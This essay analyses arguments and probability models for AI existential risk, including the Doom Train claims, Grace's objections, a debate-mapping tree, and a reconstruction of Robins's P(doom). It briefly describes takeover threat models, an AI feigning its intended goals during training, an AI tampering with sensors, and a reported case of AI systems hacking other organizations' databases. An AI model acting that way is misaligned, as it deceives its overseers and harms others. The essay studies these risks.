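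Nothing in the table corresponds to "AGI isn't coming soon", the first stop on the Doom Train. Part I begins with "if", so a person who expects the science to stall can accept all three parts. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, a reworked version by the research group that published Grace's post, explicitly assumes that humanity will develop superhuman AI at some point. It also assumes that nobody will take further special action to reduce the risk, since the case is meant to help people decide whether to take such action. Someone who expects governments to ban ASI can therefore also accept the argument as written. Of the five steps in the plain version, only the AI's power and its goals are open to dispute here.

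The reworked version also labels some objections by clause. One objection is that advanced AI should be compared with people who have the best AI tools. AI Impacts marks this as an objection to a rapid takeover and "possibly" to a gradual one. The label is useful because Part III needs only one of the two routes, so a reader convinced that no AI could destroy humanity quickly still has to consider whether AI systems could slowly accumulate power.

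Grace ends each objection by describing what the world might look like if the objection turned out to matter. If AI systems care only about the near future, for example, the world is full of clever agents with no reason to make large long-term plans. If many tasks leave little room for improvement, AI prosecutors and AI defence lawyers are both brilliant, and trials turn out much as before. Her objections are closer to stopping points because of these descriptions, since she explains how people survive as well as what is wrong with the argument.

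Some of the worlds she describes are not very safe. In one, AI systems can't own property or vote, and most people treat them with suspicion, but they are very persuasive speakers who claim to be an oppressed minority, so there is a constant risk that people will hand them power. In another, AI does only a tiny share of the world's thinking at first but most of it within several decades. By then, people have had long experience dealing with its attempts to gain power. That is a reason to expect a slower and more manageable danger.

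The low bar for "superhuman" also affects group C, much of which supports the claim that an AI slightly more capable than a person couldn't overpower humanity. A pessimist can grant this and reply that developers won't stop at slightly more capable. The sceptic then needs a reason to think people's defences would improve as fast as the AI does.

### One objection followed through

The claim that human value is fragile supports Part II. It means that an AI with values merely similar to ours would still create a future worth almost nothing. Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is an AI that has every human value except a dislike of boredom, and so might fill the future with one perfect moment, repeated endlessly.

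Grace replies that this example removes a whole component of human value, so it is weak evidence about small errors. She compares values to faces. A face without a nose no longer looks like a normal face, so faces are also fragile in Yudkowsky's sense. But AI systems that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. She shows eight generated faces she did not hand-pick, all ordinary, and admits that she once saw one made of neon green goo.

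She says a person who writes down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child who draws a face from memory might forget the nose. She guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, when Yudkowsky made the argument, and that people kept his conclusion after the methods changed. If she is right, a wide range of values around her own would also lead to a very good future, and training could easily produce an AI within that range.

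One weakness of the comparison is that a face generator produces typical faces, whereas an AI that acts on its values looks for whatever outcome scores highest. The image that scores highest on a face detector may look nothing like a face. Similarly, an AI could judge ordinary situations as people do and still give its highest score to a bizarre one, such as a world in which it has tampered with every sensor so that all seems well. Another reply is that an AI might understand human values perfectly and not care about them.

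In a neighbouring objection, Grace partly accepts the second reply. She says training might accidentally create a system that only pretends to have the intended goals, and its real goals could then be almost anything. If developers can avoid that, she thinks the remaining difference between AI and human values could be very small. So her optimism about learned values depends on whether training produces deception, which the success of face generators doesn't settle.

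If the objection succeeds anyway, Part II does not fail, because it also relies on the claim that most goals give an AI reason to control everything. But two of Grace's reasons for Part II are weaker. The first includes fragility, and the third, that training tends to produce goals nobody intended, refers back to the first to explain why such goals would be deadly. Because the reasons are numbered, a reader can trace this quickly, whereas in a collection of separate answers they would have to notice that two pages shared an assumption.

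### Objections that don't fit under one part

The first objection in group A is that "goal-directed" may not mean the same thing throughout the argument. Part I is plausible if the term means that a system reliably gets something done, since people will pay for that. Part II needs a stronger meaning, close to what economists call utility maximization, in which the system always does whatever it believes will best promote a fixed set of preferences. Only a system like that has reason to seize every resource that might help.

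Grace illustrates the range between the two with a thermostat. A better thermostat might also open and close the windows. A system much further along the range would upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire, all to keep the room at 68 degrees. She argues that businesses would stop well before that point, because a system that pursues a badly specified goal so single-mindedly would keep doing things its owner didn't want. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways.

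If she is right, Part I could be true in the weak sense and Part II in the strong sense, and the conclusion still wouldn't follow. She lists this as an objection to Part I, but it concerns the connection between the two parts. The problem would be hard to see if the case weren't written out, because each half sounds reasonable on its own. A pessimist's best answer is that people will ask AI to do things nobody has managed to do, such as preventing all disease, and that Bensinger's point about very ambitious plans then applies. The dispute is about how hard a task an AI can complete without looking for plans that involve seizing resources.

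Another objection fits partly in Part II and partly in Part III. Grace would like some good romance, and taking over the universe would probably help if it were effortless, but it would take so much effort and so many resources that the idea is laughable. The same could be true of an AI that wants to increase Amazon's market share. The objection concerns what an agent's goals give it reason to do, which is the subject of Part II. Grace puts it in group C because the answer depends on how easily an AI could take over, which is the subject of Part III. No placement would be quite right, since an AI's power partly determines which of its goals are dangerous.

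The corporations objection isn't tied to any single premise. Grace repeats the whole case with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals, those goals differ from human welfare, and a large company can do far more than any individual. Yet people don't generally expect corporations to end humanity. One can answer that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them and who coordinate badly. Grace accepts that such differences may exist, but says the case for AI catastrophe should then mention them. Her objection shows that the argument is missing something, but not which part to change, so it is more useful for improving the case than for deciding which step to reject.

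Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. A pessimist might respond by asking what would keep each of the worlds she describes that way. If each needs some lucky condition to last, the collection starts to resemble "AGI Ruin".

### Ten arguments with their own objections

All 16 objections are to one argument. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, set out several, most of them in a few numbered steps followed by selected counterarguments:

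- Competent non-aligned agents: AI systems have goals at odds with human welfare and the ability to achieve them. This is close to Grace's 2022 case.
- Second species: people dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so AI with superior abilities will dominate people.
- Loss of control via inferiority: people leave most decisions to AI because it makes them better.
- Loss of control via speed: events move too fast for people to make meaningful choices.
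- Human non-alignment: AI gives some people the power to create a future that others would consider catastrophic.
- Catastrophic tools: AI speeds up the invention of other dangerous technologies and gives more people access to them.
- Powerful black boxes: developers don't understand how their systems work inside, which makes unwanted results more likely.
- Multi-agent dynamics: AI intensifies the kind of competition that can leave everyone worse off.
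- Large impacts: AI will change a great deal, and large changes tend to bring large risks.
- Expert opinion: typical experts and forecasters often put the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment at, for example, 0.4% to 5%.

An objection to one of these arguments does not answer the others. Against the second-species argument, AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously come to dominate them. This objection is irrelevant to the catastrophic tools argument, in which the danger comes from people who use AI to develop, say, a new weapon. Similarly, a reader who is sure that AI will never have goals of its own can answer the first argument but not the third. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, the wiki page from which the post comes, illustrates the third with Henry VI, who became king as a child.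 A child monarch can have all the official power and still be unable to use it in his own interests, because his advisers are so much more competent.

Listing the ten arguments separately can make the case look stronger than it is. AI Impacts warns on the wiki page that the arguments often don't describe independent scenarios or use independent evidence, and that some use different concepts to reach the same catastrophe. In the blog post, this warning is in a footnote. The objections overlap too. Showing that AI won't become much more capable than people would weaken at least the first three arguments, but a reader has to go through each argument to find that out.

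The post included a poll on whether each argument was compelling. One commenter on AI Impacts' blog often voted no because they took the question to be whether catastrophe was likely. They noticed that an expert estimate of 5% could only be meant to show that it was possible. They said that most disputes they hear about the risk are over whether it is below 20% or above 50%, and that the ten arguments don't help with that. Another commenter thought that at least half of the arguments were very poorly defined, and that a classification should include which countermeasures suit each type of risk.

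On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* proposed that people vote on each argument by giving the probability of catastrophe they would assign if they had heard only that argument. The reader preferred this to asking how much each argument multiplies the odds, because the effect of one argument depends on which others a person has already heard.

A different reader said the counterarguments were so weak that the authors must not have been talking to good critics. This reader suggested a better one, that today's models learn from human writing and already have a sophisticated understanding of what people want, so it is less plausible that developers will fail to give them acceptable goals. This has the same problem as Grace's example of faces, because a model could understand what people want without having that as its goal.

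The argument from expert opinion did worst in the LessWrong poll, which surprised one reader. Others replied that it is an argument for people who know little about the subject, and that it can't be what persuaded the experts. Unlike the other nine arguments, it doesn't describe how a catastrophe would happen. Robins gave the same kind of reason for his low P(doom) when he cited forecasters with strong records, so a catalogue that includes expert opinion is at least fair to both sides.

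The ten arguments don't include a date, so there is no obvious place among them for the view in *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*. This reply is by an AI researcher who considers the danger absolutely real but far enough away that work on both capabilities and safety should simply continue. The researcher's thesis is about what to do now, and someone could hold it while accepting all ten arguments.

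### How the tree works

The AI Safety Camp team of Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues published its tree in May 2026 in *We made a map of the doom debate*. They begin with the range of estimates for the chance of extinction, citing a figure below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun and one above 99.99% for Yampolskiy. They wanted a framework that both men could use, a requirement they call "worldview independence". So they built the tree only from mathematical statements, since people can agree on those whatever they believe about AI.

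The statement they chose is a basic rule of probability. Let E be the event that worries someone, such as an existential catastrophe within 30 years, and let A be the set of possible worlds in which AI makes E more likely. Then

P(E) = P(A) × P(E, given A) + P(not A) × P(E, given not A).

LeCun and Yampolskiy could hardly dispute this equation. They would just enter different numbers.

Each node below the top represents a scenario and needs two numbers: the likelihood of the scenario, given the branch above it, and the likelihood of catastrophe if the scenario is true. Scenarios on the same level can't overlap and their likelihoods must add up to 100%, so a person who raises one has to lower another. The tree splits four times:

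1. Either AI makes the catastrophe more likely or it doesn't.
2. If it does, either most of the danger comes from a single AI or it comes from several.
3. If it comes from a single AI, either that AI has an internal model of the danger or it doesn't. A simple missile-detection system that a nuclear power has trusted with retaliation wouldn't have one.
4. If it has such a model, either it expects the catastrophe or it causes one by mistake.

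Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to worlds where AI makes catastrophe more likely. Within those worlds, they think there is a 25% chance that most of the danger comes from a single AI, with a 40% chance of catastrophe in that case. The other 75% goes to danger from several AIs, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe in AI-driven worlds is therefore

0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.25.

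If they also give catastrophe a 5% chance in the remaining worlds, their total is

0.60 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.17, or 17%.

The website would show 6% for the single-AI scenario, the chance that people are in such a world and the catastrophe happens (0.60 × 0.25 × 0.40). It would show 10% below that in smaller type, which is the same chance given that AI is making catastrophe more likely.

The 17% covers catastrophes of every kind, so it is higher than a P(doom) that counts only those AI causes. Users can also change the tree's labels for the danger, such as everyone's death or the release of a bioweapon, and for the number of years. A third label shows whether the figures come only from a person's own model of how events will unfold or also include outside considerations, such as other people's forecasts. Robins could have used the third label to save two versions of his estimate, one from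 his answers on the Doom Train and one that also included outside considerations.

### Finding out which numbers matter

The website's sensitivity analysis calculates how much the total changes as a person adjusts each number. In the example, raising the chance of catastrophe with several AIs from 20% to 30% increases the total by 4.5 points, while raising the chance with a single AI from 40% to 50% increases it by only 1.5 points. This person thinks a single dominant AI is more dangerous, but would learn more by studying what happens when there are several.

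The crux analysis compares two people's estimates. For each node, the website replaces the first person's number with the second's, leaves the rest alone, and shows how far the first person's total moves towards the second's. It then does the reverse. In Herrington and colleagues' example, A puts the chance of catastrophe in a world with several AIs at 10% and B puts it at 15%. Adopting B's figure would move A's total 2.2 points towards B's, and adopting A's would move B's total 2.4 points towards A's. The effects differ because A thinks such a world is about 44% likely and B thinks it is about 48% likely.

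Agreeing on one estimate can also widen the overall disagreement between two people. If A is more pessimistic than B overall but less pessimistic about one scenario, adopting B's number for that scenario makes A even more pessimistic overall. In a conversation, both people would probably feel that they had made progress. The website shows the wider gap with a bar that points the other way.

Changing one number at a time can hide a crux. For example, two people might agree that AI makes catastrophe more likely. The first is certain that the danger will come from several AIs, and gives a 20% chance of catastrophe whether there are several or only one. The second is certain that a single AI will dominate, and gives an 80% chance of catastrophe in that case but 20% if there are several. If the first person accepts only that one AI will dominate, or only the 80% estimate for that case, their total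 stays at 20%, but if they accept both, it rises to 80%. The crux does show up in the second person's results, because changing either number to the first person's would lower their total to 20%. Users should therefore look at both sets of bars.

The website includes ready-made worldviews for prominent figures. An AI generated them from public statements, and the figures have not endorsed them, so a user who looks for their crux with LeCun, for example, is comparing their views with an AI's guess at his.

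### Whether everyone can use the same branches

Although the equation is neutral, the choice of what to put in it is not. Herrington and colleagues admit that even the first split is hard to define precisely and that they debated it several times. They ask users to judge whether AI will, on balance, add to the danger or reduce it, for instance by solving problems associated with climate change. People who interpret this question differently could enter different numbers while expecting the same future.

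Readers mostly objected to the later splits. One thought it basically irrelevant whether a superintelligence has an internal model of catastrophe, and wanted to know instead whether AI progress will be sudden, whether current alignment techniques will keep working and whether governments will take extinction seriously. Another said their estimate depended most on how hard alignment is and whether countries agree to a strong ban, but the tree has no branch for either. Herrington and colleagues replied that "AI" includes much simpler systems, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, and that these pose a different kind of danger. They also agreed that parts of any shared structure will be meaningless to some people and essential to others.

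That reply is honest, but it gives up much of what worldview independence was supposed to achieve. Two people can always use the same tree, but it will help them only if it separates the futures they disagree about.

The tree classifies catastrophes, which makes it hard to find a stopping point in it. Someone who thinks people would simply switch off a dangerous AI has no branch for that objection, so they have to lower the chance of catastrophe under a single AI that knows what it is doing, under a single AI that doesn't, and under several AIs together. Someone else might enter the same low numbers because they expect alignment to be easy. The crux analysis would find no disagreement between the two, although they are optimistic for different reasons and new evidence about alignment would affect only the second person's numbers.

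Trying to cover every possible future helped Herrington and colleagues notice that they had been assuming a dangerous AI would want the catastrophe it caused. They had hardly considered that a powerful and otherwise aligned AI might make a terrible mistake, and they now think this considerably more likely than they did before. As an analogy, they imagine a chimpanzee reasoning that humans, who can fly to the moon, could never be foolish enough to cause climate change. The five-step argument leaves out this kind of accident because its third step requires the AI's goals to conflict with human survival.

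### The trees that came before

*are we locked into p doom*, by a participant in the project, describes the team's earlier work on a tree with "Dangerous AI occurs" at the top. The branch about what the AI could do grew to a dozen nodes, while the branch about the world around it had only two, for human policy and for the capacity to continue development. Both of these seemed close to certain, so there was little point in giving them probabilities. The AI branch sprawled because each new node raised a question of definition, such as what counts as a goal, or whether an AI that is merely indifferent to people is misaligned.

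The participant sorted the nodes into three kinds of claim. Empirical claims, such as "nuclear weapons exist", are about the present, and people can check them. Conditional claims depend on future events, such as AI exceeding human ability within a decade, and people can estimate their likelihood. Definitional claims, such as "Sufficiently capable AI will develop instrumental goals", look like facts but depend on what the words mean, and the participant argues that nobody can meaningfully give them a probability.

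That example is partly empirical, because once two people agree on which systems are "sufficiently capable" and what behaviour would reveal an instrumental goal, they can make a prediction that turns out to be wrong. But the diagnosis explains why the trees sprawled. If one person gives the claim 90% and another gives it 30%, they may expect the same behaviour from the same systems and disagree only about what to call it. A tool that compares their numbers would then wrongly report a crux.

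The participant then built a separate tree that starts from the world's vulnerability. It requires three things: that dangerous conditions in the world can change, that AI can change them, and that things get worse faster than people can correct them. Doom here means that AI speeds up the decline and people can't keep pace. The tree doesn't need to specify how capable or agent-like an AI must be, and it applies equally to a superintelligence and to thousands of ordinary systems whose effects add up.

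The drawback of the new definitions is that they count much more as harm. The participant concludes that harmful AI already exists, citing recommendation algorithms that damage trust in society and trading programs that make markets fragile. The participant also concedes that nobody can separate AI's contribution from that of other pressures such as climate and geopolitics, and that the result is a measure of confidence instead of a forecast. A figure of 30% from this tree might refer to a long decline that people fail to reverse, so it can't be compared with another person's 30% chance of extinction.

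## Whether the order of the stops matches what depends on what

In a tree, each question sits under the answer that makes it relevant. A line of stops can work the same way, but only if every stop depends on the ones before it. In 2026, Shapira more or less asked the commentator Destiny whether AI could destroy humanity and whether it would. These two questions form such a line, because the second matters only to someone who answers yes to the first. The 11 claims of Shapira's Doom Train are harder to order this way. One way to test them is to ask what a person must already believe before the truth of each claim makes any difference.

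Some of the order reflects what depends on what. Whether an unaligned ASI would spare people (claim 10) matters only if AI can go far beyond human intelligence, which claim 2 denies. But claims 3 and 4 could easily change places. One says that AI can't physically hurt anyone and the other says that intelligence makes it good, and if either is true, the other matters little.

### Two claims on different branches

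Claim 9 is that people will enjoy peace once they solve superalignment, and claim 10 is that an unaligned ASI will spare them. Claim 9 matters only if alignment succeeds and claim 10 only if it fails, so they can't both matter in the same future. The train still places them at consecutive stops, so a guest who has just rejected claim 8, that superalignment is tractable, must suppose at claim 9 that researchers have solved it and at claim 10 that they haven't.

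That does no harm in conversation, because people can reason about things they don't expect to happen. But it makes it harder to decide who has got off. A guest who accepts claim 9 but rejects claim 8 thinks that an aligned ASI would bring peace but that nobody will manage to build one, and so has no reason yet to expect survival. Claim 9 is therefore not a stopping point by itself.

Claim 8 has a similar gap. Shapira's guest Roko Mijic accepts it but still expects a dangerous fight over superintelligence. Even claim 10 covers only the futures in which alignment fails. Once an ASI powerful enough to kill everyone exists, and if nobody can stop it, these three claims allow people to survive in two ways:

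(alignment succeeds **and** peace follows) **or** (alignment fails **and** the ASI spares people).

Claims 8 and 9 together are enough, provided that "tractable" means researchers will solve the problem in time. Claims 9 and 10 together are also enough, whether or not researchers solve alignment. None of the three is enough alone, although each is listed as a separate stop.

### Claims that overlap, postpone or dispute the method

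Claim 5 is that "we have a safe AI development process", and claim 6 is that AI capabilities will rise at a manageable pace. A manageable pace helps only if people use the extra time to notice a dangerous system and deal with it, so claim 6 is mainly a reason to believe claim 5.

In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) gives the two claims a single probability. He rewords claim 5 to mean that if a misaligned AGI emerges, people will identify it and stop it from taking over the world. He had explained the change to Shapira a year earlier, saying that whether AI companies act responsibly is a separate question because a company that cuts corners could still catch a bad system in time.

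His version of claim 5 is clearer, but it also changes where the claim belongs in the order. People can catch a misaligned AGI only if there is one, so the question belongs after every reason to think there won't be one. Those reasons include claim 7, that AI won't try to conquer the universe, and claim 8, but both come after claim 5 on the train.

Claim 1, that AGI isn't coming soon, may only postpone the danger. If AGI arrives in 2080, people will face the other questions then, though perhaps with better answers after more years of research. Late arrival counts as an escape only if the estimate of catastrophe has a deadline. Robins's estimate roughly has one, since he thinks AGI will most likely exist by 2040 and compares his total with forecasts for 2050. Claim 2 isn't a complete escape either, because a large number of human-level systems might overpower humanity without any superintelligence.

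Claim 11, that "AI doomerism is bad epistemology", has no natural place after claim 10. Robins thinks people who say this usually mean either that "doom" is too poorly defined to discuss or that it makes no sense to give probabilities to unprecedented events. He replies to the first complaint that a word with several meanings is still usable if people specify which one they mean. He sides with the Bayesians on the second, since they treat a probability as a degree of belief and so can give one to an event that happens only once.

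If either complaint is right, it undermines the probabilities a guest has already given at the previous ten stops, so it would make more sense to settle it before claim 1. In their 2025 conversation, Robins said the difficulty of prediction counted equally against people who are sure there will be no catastrophe. Shapira answered that rejecting a way of reasoning is different from disagreeing about its results. Robins gives no probability for claim 11 and leaves it out of his calculation.

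### The form of the three claims

The shorter list that Shapira defended at LessOnline in June 2026 has a different structure. Its claims are A (godlike ASI is coming soon), B (people won't align the first ASIs) and C (even if they do, the balance of power will be lethal).

Marius, the last challenger, called this a "three-step argument chain". In a chain, every step has to hold. Shapira replied that B was "powerful on its own" and that he had asked himself about C in case he was wrong about B. So the argument has the form "A and (B or C)", and its probability is

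P(A) × [P(B) + P(not B) × P(C, given not B)].

Suppose someone gives A 80%, B 60%, and C 50% if alignment succeeds. Multiplying all three as a chain gives 24%. The correct formula, 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), gives 64%.

The form also means that a challenger has to refute either A or both B and C. In the example, completely refuting C would lower the total only from 64% to 48%. Each claim got an equal share of the event, so a listener could easily have thought the three debates were equally important.

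One complication with this form is that B doesn't mention anyone dying. An unaligned ASI might spare people, or people might catch it in time, and the longer list has separate stops for these possibilities. For A and B to be enough together, B has to mean that the first ASIs will be unaligned and that this will be fatal.

The other is the meaning of "aligned". When Ishan challenged B, he took an unaligned ASI to be one that doesn't care about humanity's interests, and Shapira didn't object. When Ishan asked about C, Shapira confirmed that an aligned ASI is one that does whatever its user wants. Together, B and C cover all the possibilities only if "aligned" means the same in both. If it means caring about humanity, C becomes much harder to defend, because that ASI would have its own reasons to prevent a lethal conflict. William made roughly this point when he argued that the first aligned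 ASI would act as a referee.

C also has conditions of its own. Shapira conceded that a single aligned ASI might keep everyone safe, and that several ASIs might negotiate a peace if all of them were intelligent enough to foresee how destructive a war would be. He expects the period in between to be lethal, when there are many powers and not all of them can see that far ahead.

### Robins's figures

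Robins has twice estimated the chance that each claim on the longer list is true, first in June 2025, in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025), and again in August 2026. Soon after the first estimates, he lowered his figure for claim 7 from 50% to 25%. The table gives the revised 2025 figures and the August 2026 figures.

| Claim | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI isn't coming soon | 15% | 5% |
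| 2. AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% |
| 3. AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% |
| 4. Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| 5 and 6. People will catch a misaligned AGI in time | 20% | 30% |
| 7. AI won't try to conquer the universe | 25% | 25% |
| 8. Superalignment is tractable | 20% | 20% |
| 9. Peace follows superalignment | 80% | 80% |
| 10. Unaligned ASI will spare us | 1% | 1% |

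Three rows changed. Robins lowered claim 1 because AI agents had improved greatly and AI had produced breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science. He lowered claim 4 partly because he had become less inclined to believe in objective moral truths. He also cites, as fairly weak evidence, AI systems that became more intelligent but still did things they admitted were wrong, such as hacking into other organizations' databases.

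He became more optimistic on claims 5 and 6. He had worried that AI might jump from harmless to deadly with no stage in between. Since then, laboratories and officials have responded to several serious but survivable incidents. He says this disproves a sudden jump, but that claim is too strong because early incidents don't rule out a later jump. His 30% estimate is more cautious, and he still thinks developers would probably fail to stop a rogue superintelligence.

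If the train really were one line with nine exits, catastrophe would require every claim in the table to be false. With the 2026 figures, the calculation would be

0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.99 = 0.066.

That is a P(doom) of about 6.6%, where doom means extinction or a comparably bad outcome. Robins reports 42.22% as what he calls his "inside view", the figure he reaches from his own reasoning about the claims before adjusting for other people's opinions.

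### A reconstruction of the branches

The difference comes from a flowchart. Robins didn't send every claim to the same exit, but he drew the branches without describing them in words. The version here is a reconstruction from his numbers:

- If claim 1 or 2 is true, people are safe.
- Otherwise, if any of claims 3, 4, 7 and 8 is true, the next question is claim 9. There is then an 80% chance of peace and a 20% chance of doom.
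- If all four are false, there is a dangerous, misaligned ASI. People survive if they catch it in time (claims 5 and 6) or if it spares them (claim 10). Otherwise they are doomed.

The 2026 total then takes four steps:

1. The chance that claims 1 and 2 are both false is 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405.
2. The chance that claims 3, 4, 7 and 8 are all false is 0.99 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.5049, so the chance that at least one is true is 0.4951.
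3. Doom after question 9 has a probability of 0.9405 × 0.4951 × 0.20 = 0.0931.
4. Doom from a misaligned ASI has a probability of 0.9405 × 0.5049 × 0.70 × 0.99 = 0.3291.

The two shares, 9.31% and 32.91%, add up to 42.22%.

The reconstruction also matches how Robins divides the futures without doom, which makes a coincidence less likely. He gives 14.58% to risky survival, where people come close to disaster and pull back, and 43.20% to safe survival. The reconstruction produces the same percentages when risky survival covers people who catch a misaligned ASI or are lucky enough to be spared, and safe survival covers everyone else who survives. With the 2025 figures, it produces a P(doom) of 37.5%, with 7.28% for risky survival and 55.18% for safe survival, exactly as he reports.

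Small changes to the branches break the match. For example, having claim 3 lead straight to safety gives 42.03%, even though that would seem more natural, since an AI that can't hurt anyone can't win a war for its owner either. The numbers don't fully determine the flowchart, though, because claims 3, 4, 7 and 8 could come in any order without changing the result, and so could the two ways of surviving a misaligned ASI.

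The reconstruction shows two errors in the single line, both of which lower the total. Without claim 9, the line gives 32.91%, which is the probability of doom from a misaligned ASI. Adding claim 9 as another exit removes four-fifths of that, even though peace between aligned ASIs would not protect people from a misaligned one. The line also leaves out the 9.31% chance that people avoid a misaligned ASI and are doomed anyway.

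### Whether the branches lead to the right questions

Robins's flowchart shows what depends on what better than the line does, but some of its branches are debatable. A superintelligence that had become morally good would presumably refuse to help its owner exterminate a rival, so it is odd that claim 4 leads to a question with a 20% chance of doom. If claims 3 and 4 both led straight to safety, his 2026 total would be 39.2%.

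Claim 1 matters more for interpreting his change of mind. His inside view rose by 4.7 percentage points between 2025 and 2026. In the reconstruction, lowering claim 1 from 15% to 5% accounts for about 4.4 of those points. His doubts about moral goodness add about five more, but his greater confidence that people would catch a misaligned AGI subtracts nearly as many.

Someone who thinks a late arrival of AGI only postpones the danger would leave out claim 1. If the other probabilities stay the same whenever AGI arrives, Robins's total would then be 44.2% for 2025 and 44.4% for 2026. By that measure, he has mostly become surer that AGI is coming soon and has hardly changed his mind about how dangerous it would be.

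### Where alignment belongs

Robins's 25% for claim 7 is the sum of three probabilities he gave in 2025: 2% that AI would have no goals of its own, 15% that its goals would match people's by default, and 8% that its goals would be different but wouldn't lead it to expand. The next question depends partly on which of these happens. If an AI's goals match people's, the natural next step is claim 9. If it has no goals, there is also the question of what its owners will do with it.

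An AI with other goals and no wish to expand fits less well, because nobody has solved superalignment in that future. Robins describes it as an AI that might take over part of the universe and leave the rest alone. That is good news only if it leaves the Earth alone, and a person who hopes for this could just as reasonably stop at claim 10. Robins gives claim 10 only 1% because he has already assumed by that point that the AI wants to conquer everything.

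Shapira would have counted the 15% under claim 8 instead. Robins reserved that claim for cases where an AI starts out misaligned and people then align it.

Robins reads claim 8 as depending on part of claim 7 being false, which would put the two in the right order. Shapira takes claim 7 to be about an AI's ambition and claim 8 to be about every kind of alignment, which gives less reason to put either first.

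The choice need not change the total. Under Shapira's arrangement, claim 7 would fall to 10%, leaving 90%. The AI would be aligned by default in 15 of those 90 points. Researchers would succeed in a fifth of the other 75, which adds another 15, so claim 8 would be 30 out of 90, or one in three. The chance that both claims are false is 60% either way (0.75 × 0.80 = 0.90 × 2/3 = 0.60). Because both claims lead to question 9, Robins's total would stay at 42.2%.

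Changing only one of the numbers distorts the total. Someone who removed alignment by default from claim 7 but left claim 8 at 20% would get 46.9%, while someone who kept it in claim 7 and also counted it in claim 8 would get 38.3%. These two people could agree completely about AI and still report totals more than eight percentage points apart.

### One fact on two branches

Robins told Shapira that he put 80% on claim 9 because he expected the most advanced ASI to take over and eliminate its competitors. He therefore thought a struggle between several evenly matched ASIs was negligibly likely. He imagined one giant AGI, perhaps controlled by the US government, that would let people have personal AGIs and step in when one of them was about to harm somebody else. Shapira was less sure, and said that if the United States had an aligned ASI slightly ahead of China's, the ASI might tell its owners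 that they could strike now and seize permanent control.

The speed of AI progress affects both this question and claims 5 and 6, but in opposite directions. Gradual progress gives people more time to catch a misaligned system, but it also gives competitors more time to catch up with the leader, which makes a world of evenly matched ASIs more likely. The line doesn't show this, because it lists "AI capabilities will rise at a manageable pace" only as a reason for optimism, three stops before the question of peace.

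In 2026, Robins raised claims 5 and 6 from 20% to 30% because he had come to expect the risks to emerge gradually, but he left claim 9 at 80%. These estimates could be consistent, since progress might be gradual at first and very fast near the end, or a small lead might be enough to win. But if he decided that slower progress made peace less likely, lowering claim 9 to 70% would bring his total to 46.9%, almost exactly what it would have been if he had never become more optimistic about claims 5 and 6.

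## Whether the stops can be multiplied, and whether a sceptic must choose one

Robins gets his total by multiplying probabilities along the branches, which can turn many small doubts into a large one. Suppose an argument for catastrophe needs ten steps, and a sceptic thinks each is 90% likely to hold. If the steps are independent, meaning that learning whether one holds would not change the probability of the others, the chance that all ten hold is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the steps either all hold or all fail, the chance is 90%. If exactly one step is bound to fail and nobody knows which, the chance is zero.

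The independent case shows why a sceptic needn't choose a stop. This sceptic thinks doom is unlikely, at 35%, but would still reject every stop in turn, because each has only a 10% chance of being true. These views are consistent, just as a person can be sure that a raffle will have a winner without expecting any particular ticket to win. The case contradicts what Robins took the Doom Train to imply, that anyone who doesn't believe in doom must agree with at least one of its 11 claims. Yet Robins described his own optimism in much the same way as this sceptic might when he talked to Shapira in 2025. He had no confidence in any one future, but he found the range of futures in which people end up mostly fine more plausible than the range in which they don't.

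### What a later step has to assume

Steps don't have to be independent for multiplication to work. For any three steps,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

This is always true, but the later numbers are hard to choose. The figure for C has to be the one a person would give after learning that A and B had both happened, which may be very different from the one they would give today.

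Suppose someone can't tell whether advanced AI will be hard or easy to control, and gives each possibility 50%. Each of five safeguards has a 90% chance of failing if AI is hard to control and a 10% chance if it is easy, so its overall chance of failing is 50%. The chance that all five fail is 29.5%, more than nine times the 3% or so that comes from multiplying five 50% figures. Multiplying them ignores that one failure would be strong evidence that AI is hard to control, which raises the chance of a second failure to 82%. After two failures, the chance of a third is 89%.

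### Six stages for Donald Trump

Yudkowsky named this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example in *Multiple stage fallacy* is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March Trump had passed four of them, and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%, while Silver's figures for the last two stages implied 25%.

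The 2% may have been a reasonable forecast at the time, since Trump's success surprised many people. Silver more likely erred in supposing that a candidate who had won four stages would still have only an even chance at each of the next two. He knew about conditional probability, but people find it hard to imagine four surprises and change their minds as much as they would if the surprises really happened.

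Yudkowsky also argues that some of the listed stages may be unnecessary because the outcome can be reached another way. For example, Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the convention, never took place. Yudkowsky adds that people prefer moderate probabilities, so anyone who wants an event to look unlikely can divide it into more stages. A person who is reluctant to go above 80% for anything will give a ten-stage event at most an 11% chance, whatever the event is. He advised people never to reason this way.

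That advice seems too strong. Yudkowsky's other example was an estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of people for later revival, would work. The blogger jefftk, who made the estimate, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made every figure conditional on the earlier ones. For instance, he thought the cost of simulating a revived person on a computer was unlikely to be the obstacle, because a society that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He could find no alternative route to success that added more than a fraction of a percent. He was not looking for reasons to say no, since he would have signed up if the total had been high enough. He admitted that the many kinds of "other" failure in his first version added up to 75%.

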